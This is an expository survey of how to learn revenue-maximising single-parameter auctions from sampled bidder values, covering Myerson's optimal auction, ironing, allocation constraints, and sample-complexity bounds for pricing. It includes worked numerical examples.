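# Learning revenue-maximising single-parameter auctions from samples, from one item to arbitrary allocation constraints

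## The problem: designing an auction from records of bidders' values

An auction uses bids to decide who gets what and how much each bidder pays. Search engines sell advertising slots this way, and governments sell radio licences. For a seller who wants the highest expected revenue, the best auction depends on how much bidders are likely to be willing to pay. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) shows how to find that auction when the seller knows the exact probability distribution of each bidder's value, which is the most that bidder is willing to pay.

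Sellers rarely have such a distribution, but they do have records. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) gives the example of Yahoo, where analysts estimated value distributions from recent bids in keyword auctions and used them to set reserve prices, the minimum an advertiser must pay per click. Estimates are always somewhat wrong, and Myerson closed his own paper with the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning. Since Cole and Roughgarden first presented their work in 2014, computer scientists have worked out how many records a seller needs to build an auction that earns nearly as much as the one she would build if she knew the distribution exactly. They first showed that this number is polynomial in the size of the problem for one item, and have since extended the result to any constraint on who may win, provided that a single number describes each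 bidder's preferences.

### One value per bidder

A seller faces $n$ bidders. Bidder $i$ has a private value $v_i$ between 0 and $H$, the most he would pay for a full unit. The seller chooses an allocation $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ from a feasible set $X$, the allocation constraint, where $x_i$ is the amount bidder $i$ receives, between 0 and 1. Bidder $i$ pays $p_i$ and gets utility $v_i x_i - p_i$. The auction is called single-parameter because $v_i$ alone describes bidder $i$'s preferences. With one indivisible item, $X$ is the set of vectors whose entries add up to at most 1, and $x_i$ is the probability that bidder $i$ wins.

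An auction is truthful if, whatever the others bid, bidding his true value is best for every bidder and never leaves him worse off than not taking part. The first condition is called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). The seller loses no revenue by considering only truthful auctions. By Myerson's revelation principle, she can take any equilibrium of any auction, ask bidders for their values, and place the bids they would have placed in that equilibrium. A bidder who gained by lying to her could have gained in the original auction by bidding differently. This argument shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, not that it is best whatever the others bid, but Cole and Roughgarden note that the best auction truthful in the stronger sense earns just as much. The stronger sense also suits a seller who does not know the distributions.

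Truthfulness pins down the payments almost completely. Fix the other bids, and write $x(v)$ and $p(v)$ for what one bidder gets and pays when he bids $v$. A bidder with value $v$ must not gain by bidding $w$, and a bidder with value $w$ must not gain by bidding $v$:

$$v\,x(v)-p(v)\ \ge\ v\,x(w)-p(w),\qquad w\,x(w)-p(w)\ \ge\ w\,x(v)-p(v).$$

Add the two and the payments cancel, leaving $(v-w)(x(v)-x(w))\ge 0$. So the allocation rule has to be monotone: a higher bid never gets less. Rearrange them instead, and the bidder's utility at $v$ exceeds his utility at $w$ by something between $(v-w)\,x(w)$ and $(v-w)\,x(v)$. As $w$ approaches $v$ the two bounds meet, so utility rises at rate $x(v)$. If a bidder with value 0 pays nothing, this leaves one possible payment:

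$$p(v)=v\,x(v)-\int_0^v x(z)\,dz .$$

Under this formula, a bidder who can only win or lose pays his threshold, the lowest bid at which he would still have won, if he wins. If he can receive a share, he pays for each additional part at the lowest bid that would have won it. Suppose a bidder gets nothing for bids below 0.3, half a unit for bids from 0.3 up to 0.7, and a full unit for bids of 0.7 or more. If he bids 0.9, he pays 0.3 per unit for the first half and 0.7 per unit for the second, for a total of 0.5.

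The formula contains no probabilities, so bidders still do best by telling the truth even if the seller builds the auction from a badly mistaken distribution, as Myerson pointed out in his closing remarks. The only harm from bad data is lost revenue, which is a large part of why learning an auction from data is manageable.

### Myerson's optimal auction

Start with one bidder and a price. Let $F$ be the distribution of his value and $f$ its density. If the seller wants to sell with probability $q$, she must charge the value $v(q)$ that he exceeds with probability $q$, and she earns

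$$R(q)=q\cdot v(q).$$

The revenue curve gives the expected revenue from offering one bidder a price that they accept with probability $q$. For a value uniform on [0,1], the curve is $q(1-q)$, which peaks at $q=1/2$, so the best price is 0.5 and the expected revenue is 0.25. For a value uniform on [0,2], the curve is $2q(1-q)$, the best price is 1, and the expected revenue is 0.5.

The slope of the revenue curve is the virtual value. Differentiating gives

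$$\varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)} .$$

To sell a little more often, the seller has to lower her price. She gains $v$ from the marginal buyer but loses some money on every buyer with a higher value, and the fraction measures that loss per extra sale. The net gain per extra sale is her marginal revenue, and Alaei, Fu and colleagues credit Bulow and Roberts with showing that Myerson's auction maximises it.

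Virtual values matter because of an identity: in any truthful auction in which a bidder with the lowest value gets and pays nothing, expected revenue equals the expected total virtual value of the winners,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i(v)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \varphi_i(v_i)\,x_i(v)\Big].$$

The revenue curve gives a quick proof. With the other bids fixed, bidder $i$ faces a threshold that he exceeds with some probability $\theta$, so his expected payment is $R_i(\theta)$. The virtual value is the slope of $R_i$, and $R_i$ starts from 0, so $R_i(\theta)$ is also the integral of his virtual value over the cases in which he wins. Averaging over the others' bids and summing over bidders gives the identity. If a bidder's share rises in steps, the argument applies to each step separately. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) derive the same identity from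 the payment formula by swapping the order of two integrals and integrating by parts.

The seller can now treat each profile of bids separately, computing the virtual values and picking the allocation in $X$ with the highest total $\sum_i\varphi_i(v_i)x_i$. The formula above then gives the payments. If each virtual value rises with the bid, the allocation rule is monotone and the auction is truthful.

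The revenue-maximising auction can give the item to the lower bidder. Suppose Anna's value is uniform on [0,1] and Ben's is uniform on [0,2]. For a value uniform on $[0,b]$ the virtual value is $2v-b$, so hers is $2v-1$ and his is $2v-2$. If Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Anna wins. She pays 0.7, the bid at which her virtual value would equal Ben's.

On this pair of bids the seller earns less than she would in an ordinary second-price auction, where Ben would win and pay Anna's bid of 0.8. She accepts the loss because Ben's value might be close to 2, and he now has to bid 1.3 to beat Anna's 0.8. Averaged over all bids, the optimal auction earns 31/48, about 0.646, and the second-price auction earns 5/12, about 0.417. Most of the gap comes from reserve prices. A second-price auction that ignores bids below a reserve of 0.5 for Anna and 1 for Ben earns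 0.625. Letting Anna sometimes beat a higher bid from Ben adds the remaining 3 per cent or so. Because of the reserves, the seller sometimes keeps the item although somebody wants it. With bids of 0.4 from Anna and 0.9 from Ben, for example, both virtual values are negative and nobody wins.

Virtual values do not always rise with the bid. In *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a value that equals 1/2 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise uniform on [0,1]. A bidder at 1/2 has virtual value 0.5, while one just above 1/2 has virtual value close to 0. If the seller ranked bidders by virtual value, a bidder could lose by raising his bid, so the auction would not be truthful.

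Myerson's repair, called ironing, replaces the revenue curve with the lowest concave curve on or above it and uses the slope of that curve instead. In the example, the new curve is straight for values from 0.5 to about 0.683, so they all get the same ironed virtual value, about 0.366. In effect, the seller treats all these bids as if they were 0.5. She loses no revenue by doing so. A threshold with winning probability $\theta$ brings in $R_i(\theta)$, which is at most the height of the ironed curve there, so no truthful auction can earn more than its expected ironed virtual value. The auction that maximises ironed virtual value attains this bound because it never places a threshold inside a straight stretch, where the two curves differ.

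### Four constraints

The derivation did not depend on there being only one item. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing Mechanism Design to Algorithm Design via Machine Learning*, remark that Myerson's auction extends trivially to arbitrary supply constraints. But when such an auction is learned from data, the shape of $X$ affects which methods work and how many samples they need. Four constraints cover most of the differences.

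In the simplest setting, the seller has one item. In another, she has $k$ identical copies and each bidder wants at most one. In a third, due to Chen and colleagues, bidder A conflicts with both B and C, but B and C can win together. For example, A might want a whole hall, while B and C each want half. The last is a public project, such as a bridge, that serves everybody or nobody.

A constraint is downward-closed if removing a winner from an allowed set of winners always leaves an allowed set. It is a matroid if, in addition, whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one. Matroids are the downward-closed constraints for which a greedy rule always maximises the winners' total virtual value. Under this rule, the seller goes through the bidders from the highest virtual value down, admits each one who still fits, and stops when the virtual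 values turn negative. One item and $k$ copies are both matroids. The hall is downward-closed, but it is not a matroid, because {A} is smaller than {B, C} and neither B nor C can join A. The bridge is not even downward-closed. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (Morgenstern and Roughgarden, 2015) covers it under arbitrary single-parameter settings, in which any family of winning sets may be allowed as long as the seller can also serve nobody.

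The table shows the result of Myerson's auction under each constraint for three bidders, A, B and C. A's virtual value is 0.6, B's is 0.4, and C's is either 0.3 or −0.5. The rank is the largest total amount the seller can allocate at once.

| Constraint | Who may win | Type | Rank | Winners if C has 0.3 | Winners if C has −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | any one bidder, or nobody | matroid | 1 | A | A |
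| Two copies | any one or two bidders, or nobody | matroid | 2 | A and B | A and B |
| A excludes B and C | A; B; C; B and C; or nobody | downward-closed, not a matroid | 2 | B and C | A |
| Public project | all three, or nobody | arbitrary winning sets | 3 | all three | all three |

In the hall example, a greedy rule would have admitted A and missed the better pair. In the bridge example, C wins in the last column despite a negative virtual value, because the seller cannot build for A and B alone and the total virtual value is positive. If all three values are uniform on [0,1], that column corresponds to bids of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.25. The thresholds are then 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so C pays nothing.

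The most general constraints limit how much each bidder receives, not just which bidders can win together. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-$\varepsilon$ Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) covers every set $X$ of feasible allocations inside $[0,1]^n$. This includes any family of winning sets, with lotteries over the sets giving the points between them. It also includes constraints that no list of winning sets can describe, such as $x_A^2+x_B^2\le 1$ for the amounts of a shared resource that two users receive. Under that constraint, the best allocation moves along a curve as the bids change, so the auction has infinitely many possible outcomes.

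### What the seller knows

Cole and Roughgarden set up the model that most later work uses. Each bidder $i$ has a value drawn independently from a distribution $F_i$, and these distributions may differ. The seller does not know the product distribution $F=F_1\times\dots\times F_n$, but she has $N$ independent value profiles drawn from it, which give her $N$ samples per bidder. She uses them to choose a truthful auction and commits to it before a new profile is drawn from $F$. The benchmark for her revenue on the new profile is the expected revenue of Myerson's auction for $F$.

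A "bidder" here can stand for a category of customer, so the same person need not come back $N$ times. Cole and Roughgarden's bounds carry over to groups of bidders who share a distribution, with $N$ samples from each group. Independence between bidders is a much more substantial assumption. In Myerson's example of two bidders with correlated values, the optimal auction uses side bets between the seller and each bidder to extract the full value of the item, which is impossible when values are independent.

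The guarantee has to hold for every $F$ in some allowed class, with $N$ chosen beforehand. The class must be restricted, even with a single bidder. Suppose his value is $M^2$ with probability $1/M$ and 0 otherwise. The best price is $M^2$ and earns $M$ on average, but if $M$ is much larger than $N$, all the samples are probably 0 and the seller cannot tell what to charge. Researchers rule out such cases either by capping values at $H$ or by limiting how heavy the upper tail can be, through conditions called regularity and monotone hazard rate.

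The sample complexity is the number of samples per bidder that achieves a given error for every allowed distribution. The worst distribution may be different for each $N$, so this number can overstate how hard a particular market is. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the distribution and lets the number of samples grow. For one buyer whose possible values are separate points, such as whole numbers of cents, it gives a pricing algorithm whose error shrinks almost exponentially in the number of samples, provided that some finite price achieves the optimal revenue. No worst-case guarantee can be that fast. A seller who must choose $N$ before knowing her market still needs the worst-case number.

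Papers state the error in two ways. An auction is optimal up to an additive $\varepsilon$ if its expected revenue is at least the optimum minus $\varepsilon$, and up to a multiplicative $\varepsilon$ if its expected revenue is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the optimum. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026) notes that a multiplicative guarantee stays the same when all values are multiplied by the same factor, and that it requires accuracy relative to an optimum the seller does not know. An additive $\varepsilon$ is an amount of money, so its size is meaningful only relative to $H$.

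The difference between additive and multiplicative error matters when the optimal revenue is small. Take a bidder whose value is 1 with probability 1/1000 and 0 otherwise. The optimal revenue is 0.001, so a seller who sells nothing is within an additive 0.01 of it. A seller with a multiplicative target has to find the rare buyer, and is likely to need about a thousand samples to see one. With one item and no value below 1, a price of 1 always sells, so the optimum is at least 1 and an additive error of $\varepsilon$ is a multiplicative error of at most $\varepsilon$. Cole and Roughgarden worked with multiplicative error and averaged over the samples. Chen and colleagues, like many others since 2014, use additive error and require the bound to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky set of samples.

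Two earlier lines of work came close to this model. Elkind's *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* (2007) considers one item and bidders with finitely many possible values, where the seller knows the possible values but not their probabilities. The bidders reveal their values only to a trusted third party, so the seller can only try out auctions and compare their revenue. With $n$ bidders and $K$ possible values per bidder, about $n^2K^2$ comparisons of two auctions suffice to find the optimal one. Elkind observed that the seller could make these comparisons approximately by running the auctions many times, but did not work out how many runs that takes.

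Balcan and colleagues dropped the distribution and used the bidders themselves as the data. They split the bidders at random into two halves, compute the best offer for each half, and make that offer to the other half. Nobody's bid affects the offer he receives, so no bidder gains by lying. For a digital good, which the seller can copy without limit, this earns a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of what the best single price would earn, once the number of bidders reaches the order of $(h/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $h$ is the highest possible value. The results require unlimited supply, meaning that serving one bidder never prevents the seller from serving another, so they don't cover even a single-item auction.

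### Too poor a class, or too rich

A seller with samples could list some auctions, compute what each would have earned on the recorded profiles, and run the one that earned the most. This can go wrong in two opposite ways, and Morgenstern and Roughgarden organise their analysis around the balance between them.

The best auction on her list may earn less than the optimal auction, and this shortfall is the list's representation error. If she considers only second-price auctions without reserves, then with Anna and Ben she will earn 0.417 against a possible 0.646, however many samples she has. Adding a reserve price common to all bidders does not always close the gap. Cole and Roughgarden cite a result that, when bidders' distributions differ, a second-price auction with even the best such reserve may earn no more than half of the optimal revenue.

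The seller's list of candidate auctions may instead be too large. Suppose it includes every truthful auction. One of these memorises the records. If the bids of everyone but bidder $i$ exactly match a recorded profile in which $i$ had the highest value, it offers him the item at that value. Otherwise it sells nothing. This auction is truthful because no bidder's own bid affects the price he faces. On the records it always earns the highest value, which no auction can improve on. On a fresh profile from continuous distributions, the other bids match no record, so it earns zero.

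The standard protection against this overfitting is uniform convergence, which means having enough samples that the average revenue of every auction on the list, measured on the records, is simultaneously within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected revenue. The auction that earns the most on the records then has expected revenue within $2\varepsilon$ of the best on the list. The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the list is, which learning theorists measure by its pseudo-dimension.

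The memorising auction does perfectly on the samples by exploiting which of Anna's values occurred with which of Ben's. Under a product distribution those pairings are due to chance, so a seller who knows that the values are independent can ignore them. She can keep a separate list of samples for each bidder, treat each list as that bidder's distribution, and run Myerson's auction for those distributions. But virtual values depend on the density $f$, and a list of samples has no density.

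## Setting a price for one bidder

With a single bidder, the seller does not need to know the density. There are no other bids, so the threshold he has to meet is a fixed number and the auction is a take-it-or-leave-it price. No truthful auction, even a randomised one, earns more on average than the best such price, a result of Myerson's that Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2018) recall in *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* A price $p$ earns $p\cdot\Pr[v\ge p]$ on average, and the seller can estimate that probability by the share of her samples that are at least $p$.

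The obvious procedure is for the seller to compute what each price would have earned on the samples and charge the one that would have earned the most. She only has to check the sampled values, because raising a price to the next sample above it loses no recorded sale. If she sorts the samples from highest to lowest, $v_{(1)}\ge v_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge v_{(N)}$, she picks the $v_{(i)}$ that maximises $i\cdot v_{(i)}$. Babaioff and colleagues call this empirical revenue maximisation.

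Suppose the records are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Price | Records at or above it | Revenue per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 |

The seller charges 10 because of one record. If that record had been 8, a price of 8 would have scored 1.6 and she would have charged 3. She also can't infer much from one record about how often she will meet such a bidder. If only one bidder in twenty would pay 10, that price earns 0.5 on average, not 2.0, but five records will still include at least one such bidder 23 per cent of the time.

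### Heavy tails and the guard

More records don't solve this problem when the tail is heavy enough. For example, a bidder might accept a price $p\ge 2$ with probability $1/(2(p-1))$ and a lower price with probability $2/(p+2)$. The best price is 2, which earns 1 on average, while very high prices earn barely more than 0.5. Among $N$ records, the highest exceeds $N$ with probability about 0.39, whether $N$ is a thousand or a million. When that happens, charging the highest record appears to earn more than 1, because one sale in $N$ at a price above $N$ averages more than 1. The seller then sets her price at one of the few highest records and loses almost half the revenue.

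In *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample*, Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2014) deal with this by having the seller fix a fraction $c$ and consider only prices that at least $cN$ of her samples reach, which rules out the highest samples. With $c=0.4$ and the five records above, 10 drops out and she charges 3. The rule loses her revenue if the best price sells only rarely, so the right $c$ depends on what she is willing to assume about the distribution.

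### Three assumptions about the bidder's value

The simplest assumption is that values are **bounded** by a known $H$. This rules out rare bidders with enormous values but allows any distribution below the cap. Multiplicative guarantees also need a floor, so values are usually assumed to lie in $[1,H]$. The best price then earns at least 1 and cannot exceed $H$, so it sells with probability at least $1/H$. With enough samples, a guard of $c=1/(2H)$ is therefore safe.

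A distribution has a **monotone hazard rate** (MHR) if $f(v)/(1-F(v))$ never falls as $v$ rises. This ratio is the rate at which bidders still willing to pay $v$ drop out as the price rises past $v$. The virtual value is $v$ minus the inverse of the hazard rate, so it rises at least as fast as $v$. Uniform and exponential distributions are MHR, but power laws are not, and the exponential has the heaviest tail of any MHR distribution. The best price for an MHR distribution always sells with probability at least $1/e$, about 0.37, so it is never a price that only a few samples reach, and the procedure works even without a guard. The assumption is strong, though, and Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos (2026) point out in *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* that researchers have observed value distributions that violate it.

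A distribution is **regular** if the virtual value never falls as the value rises, or equivalently if the revenue curve $R(q)$ is concave. Every MHR distribution is regular, but regular distributions can have much heavier tails. In the extreme case, a bidder accepts a price $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$ and has an infinite expected value. The bidder in the heavy-tail example above is regular too. Regularity excludes still heavier tails and any distribution that needs ironing. *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2018) notes that mixtures of ordinary distributions can be irregular, so regularity may not hold for a seller who faces two distinct types of customer.

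Under regularity the guard can be as low as the error the seller will tolerate. Suppose the best price sells with probability $q^*<\varepsilon$. The revenue curve is concave and $R(1)\ge 0$, so

$$R(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q^*}\,R(q^*)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,R(q^*).$$

Lowering the price until it sells with probability $\varepsilon$ costs at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the revenue.

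The seller has to know which assumption holds, because the right guard depends on it. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, warn that with a guard chosen for bounded values, revenue converges to the optimum far too slowly on some regular distributions, and that with no guard it may not converge to the optimum at all. Their method deliberately underestimates the distribution and does not require the seller to choose a guard based on the assumption.

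The bidder in the previous section whose value is $M^2$ with probability $1/M$ shows that some assumption is necessary. Regularity rules out this bidder by making common values informative about rare ones. Concavity implies $R(1/2)\ge R(q^*)/2$, and the price that sells half the time is $2R(1/2)$, so a regular bidder's value is at least the optimal revenue with probability at least $1/2$. If the optimal revenue is $M$, a long run of zero samples is therefore unlikely.

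### One sample, or two

A seller who has no samples and knows only that the bidder's value lies in $[1,h]$ can still guarantee herself a fraction of that value, on average, by choosing her price at random. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives the best way to do this. The seller charges 1 with probability $\rho=1/(1+\ln h)$ and spreads the remaining probability over prices $p$ between 1 and $h$ with density $\rho/p$. A bidder with value $v$ then pays $\rho+\int_1^v p\cdot(\rho/p)\,dp=\rho v$ on average, so she collects a fraction $\rho$ of his value whatever it is. No other rule guarantees a larger fraction of the optimal revenue. For $h=100$, $\rho$ is about 18 per cent, and it shrinks to zero as $h$ grows.

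One sample from a regular distribution does far better, and without any bound on the value. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues, who first presented the result in 2010, showed that a seller who simply charges the value she has sampled earns at least half the optimal revenue on average. The proof needs only the revenue curve. A value drawn at random from $F$ is equally likely to sit at any sale probability $q$ between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue from charging it is the average height of the curve, which equals the area under it:

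$$\int_0^1 R(q)\,dq .$$

Because $R$ is concave, this area contains the triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and the peak $(q^*,R(q^*))$. The triangle has base 1 and height $R(q^*)$, so its area is half the optimal revenue.

The same fact follows from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that a second-price auction with two bidders, whose values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, earns at least as much expected revenue as the optimal auction with one. Each bidder in the second-price auction faces the other's value as a price, so by symmetry each contributes at least half of the optimal one-bidder revenue.

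For a value uniform on [0,1], the area under $q(1-q)$ is 1/6 and the optimum is 1/4, so using one sample as the price earns two thirds of the optimum. The worst case is half, when the curve is close to a triangle. If the bidder accepts $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$, the curve is $1-q$, its area is 1/2, and the optimum is 1.

Huang and colleagues show that no deterministic rule has a better guarantee across all regular distributions than charging the sample itself. If the bidder's value is always $v$, charging more than the sample earns nothing, so a rule with any guarantee must never charge more than the sample. For a bidder who accepts a price $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$, revenue rises with the price, so charging less than the sample lowers revenue. Randomising improves the guarantee, but the improvement that Babaioff and colleagues cite from Fu and co-authors is only $5\times10^{-9}$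 of the optimum.

Under the MHR assumption, the seller can do better by charging slightly less than the sample. Huang and colleagues prove that charging 0.85 times the sample guarantees 0.589 of the optimum. No deterministic rule can guarantee more than $e/4\approx 0.68$. The discount matters most when the distribution is tightly concentrated, because a sample from a narrow interval has an even chance of exceeding the next bidder's value, and a small price cut makes the sale nearly certain.

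The best possible guarantee for MHR distributions is still unknown, according to Kleer and colleagues. They solve the problem exactly for a more demanding benchmark, the bidder's expected value, which is what a seller would earn if she knew each bidder's value. Charging the average of the $N$ samples guarantees a fraction $(N/(N+1))^{N+1}$ of this benchmark, and no rule guarantees more. The fraction is 1/4 for one sample and approaches $1/e$ as $N$ grows. Even a seller who knew the distribution could not guarantee more than $1/e$ with a posted price.

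A second sample improves the worst-case guarantee but can reduce revenue on particular distributions. With two samples, empirical revenue maximisation charges the higher one if it is at least twice the lower one, and otherwise charges the lower. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this guarantees strictly more than half the optimum over all regular distributions, but they also find regular distributions for which it earns less than a single sample would. In their example, every price from 1 to 10 earns exactly 1, and all the bidders worth 10 or more have values just above 10. A price taken from this top group loses some of the sales within the group. One sample earns 0.95 on average. Two samples earn about 0.917, because the rule charges the higher sample whenever the two are far apart, and so it charges a top-group price more often. Whether the worst-case guarantee keeps improving with three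 or more samples was still open when they wrote.

### How many samples for a price within $\varepsilon$

Huang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the number of samples a seller needs to earn a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the optimal revenue, and these bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound for regular distributions comes from Dhangwatnotai and colleagues, and the one for bounded values also follows from the work of Balcan and colleagues on digital goods. The last two columns of the table leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only how the required number of samples grows.

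| Assumption | Samples | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | 32 | 1,000 |
| Values in $[1,H]$ | $H\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $100H$ | $10{,}000H$ |
| Regular | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Any distribution, compared only with prices that sell with probability at least $s$ | $s^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $100/s$ | $10{,}000/s$ |

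*Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) still uses these as benchmarks. For additive error and values in [0,1], the general bounds of Guo and colleagues give about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for one bidder.

Most of the differences in the number of samples needed come from how rarely the relevant prices sell. If a price sells with probability $q$, the number of sales among $N$ samples is about $qN$, give or take $\sqrt{qN}$, so the relative error in the seller's estimate is about $1/\sqrt{qN}$. Reducing this error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(q\varepsilon^2)$ samples. With values in $[1,H]$, $q$ can be as small as $1/H$, so the seller needs about $H/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With a regular distribution, the guard lets the seller ignore prices that sell with probability less than $\varepsilon$, so about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are enough.

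For MHR distributions the relevant prices sell at least a constant fraction of the time, so this argument gives a bound of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. The true sample complexity is smaller, $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, so a seller can find a nearly optimal price with fewer samples than she would need to estimate the revenue from that price.

First, she only has to compare prices, and the errors in her estimates for neighbouring prices largely cancel. Take two prices that sell with probabilities $q$ and $q+d$. A sample above both prices counts for both, so a surplus of high samples inflates the two estimates in nearly the same proportion. The estimates can end up in the wrong order if the number of samples between the two prices is far from its expected value of about $dN$. That number typically varies by about $\sqrt{dN}$. If the worse price earns a fraction $\Delta$ less than the better one, the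 deviation has to be about $\Delta N$ to reverse the order, which is unlikely once $N$ is well above $d/\Delta^2$.

Second, the revenue curve of an MHR distribution bends sharply at its peak. Huang and colleagues prove that

$$R(q^*)-R(q)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,(q^*-q)^2\,R(q^*),$$

so a price that loses only a fraction $\Delta$ must be within about $2\sqrt{\Delta}$ of the best one in sale probability. Putting $d\approx\sqrt\Delta$ into $d/\Delta^2$ gives $\Delta^{-3/2}$, and the seller only cares about losses of $\varepsilon$ or more. A general regular curve can be almost flat or perfectly straight near its peak, so it offers no such help. The saving is also special to one bidder: with several, the lower bound of Guo and colleagues for MHR distributions is back to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ per bidder.

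The lower bounds apply to every pricing rule, including randomised ones. For each assumption, Huang and colleagues construct two distributions that are hard to tell apart, but no price is nearly optimal for both. A rule that does well on both could therefore be used to tell them apart from samples. If the two distributions differ only on a share $s$ of the probability, by a factor of about $1\pm g$, telling them apart takes around $1/(sg^2)$ samples.

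For bounded values, the lower bound uses two distributions. In both, the bidder's value is 1 except with probability $2/H$, when it is either $H$ or 2. A price of $H$ earns $1+4\varepsilon$ in the first distribution, where $H$ is slightly more likely than 2, and $1-4\varepsilon$ in the second, where it is slightly less likely. A price of 1 earns 1 in both. Only about one sample in $H/2$ differs from 1, and each of those is like a toss of a coin with a bias of $2\varepsilon$, so the seller needs about $H/\varepsilon^2$ samples to tell the distributions apart.

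The two regular distributions differ only in the top $6\varepsilon$ of the probability, with a relative difference of order $\varepsilon$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. For the MHR case, one distribution is uniform on $[1,2]$, where the best price is 1, and the other has slightly less probability near 1, which raises the best price by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. These two differ on a share of the probability of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, with a relative difference also of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ samples.

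The constants can be small. For regular distributions, Huang and colleagues' theorem puts the minimum at $(1-6\varepsilon)^2/(486\,\varepsilon^3)$, which is 9 samples for 95 per cent of the optimal revenue and 1,819 for 99 per cent. (They print 12 and 1,935, the values of the formula without the square.)

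## Running the optimal auction for the observed samples

A seller with one item and several bidders needs more than a price for each bidder, because two of them may both be willing to pay their prices. Myerson's auction chooses between them by comparing their virtual values. The most direct way to apply it to samples is to run it for the product empirical distribution, in which bidders are independent and each bidder's value is equally likely to be any of his own $N$ samples. Gonczarowski and Nisan (2017), in *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments*, call this the most natural approach.

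### From records to virtual values

A list of records has a revenue curve even though it has no density, and virtual values are the slopes of that curve. Elkind worked out the optimal auction for distributions with finitely many values. The algorithm works as follows on $N$ records per bidder.

1. Sort one bidder's records from highest to lowest, $v_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge v_{(N)}$. For each record, plot the point $\big(\tfrac jN,\ \tfrac jN v_{(j)}\big)$, which gives the share of records that would accept the price $v_{(j)}$ and the revenue per record at that price. Add the point $(0,0)$.
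2. Draw the lowest concave curve on or above these points, their concave hull.
3. Take the slope of the hull between $\tfrac{j-1}N$ and $\tfrac jN$ as the ironed virtual value of $v_{(j)}$.
4. Repeat for every bidder. Give the item to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, unless all of them are negative. The winner pays the lowest of his own recorded values with which he would still have won.

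Elkind instead adds up virtual values from the lowest record and takes the highest convex curve below the totals, which gives the same slopes. The seller then ranks every recorded value of every bidder by ironed virtual value, and the highest-ranked bid wins if its ironed virtual value is above zero. A new bid will usually fall between two of the bidder's records, and Gonczarowski and Nisan treat it as if it were the lower one. A bid below all of a bidder's records never wins.

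In the earlier example with records 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the point for 4 has height 1.6, which is its revenue per record. The line from the point for 10, at height 2, to the point for 3, at height 1.8, passes above the point for 4 at height 1.9. The hull therefore skips that point, and records 3 and 4 share a single slope.

| Record | Slope before ironing | Ironed virtual value | Ironed virtual value without the 10 |
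|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −2 |

Removing the 10 from the samples changes every other virtual value. The seller refuses a bid of 4 while the 10 is included, even when nobody else wants the item, but once it is removed she ranks that bid above any rival with a virtual value below 4.

### Why the errors are hard to control

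Before ironing, the slope that belongs to a record is

$$v_{(j)}-(j-1)\big(v_{(j-1)}-v_{(j)}\big),$$

the record minus the gap to the next one up, multiplied by the number of higher records. This is the sample version of $v-(1-F(v))/f(v)$, with the gap between neighbouring records standing in for the density. It is a poor stand-in. Suppose the values are exponential with mean 1, so that the true virtual value is $v-1$. The seller should subtract exactly 1 from each record. What she actually subtracts, from every record but the highest, is a random number that is itself exponential with mean 1, and this is so whether she has a hundred records or a million. Ironing averages slopes over neighbouring records, so the ironed virtual values do improve with more data, but they improve more slowly than the heights of the curve.

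Even a very good estimate of the sale probabilities can give poor virtual values at some points. Cole and Roughgarden point out that a virtual value can change arbitrarily fast where the density changes fast, even for a distribution with a monotone hazard rate. Suppose Anna's value has density 0.2 between 0 and 1 and density 8 between 1 and 1.1. Her virtual value is close to −3 just below 1 and 0.9 at 1. If the seller is slightly wrong about where the density jumps, the estimated virtual value is off by almost 4 for bids between the true jump and the estimated one.

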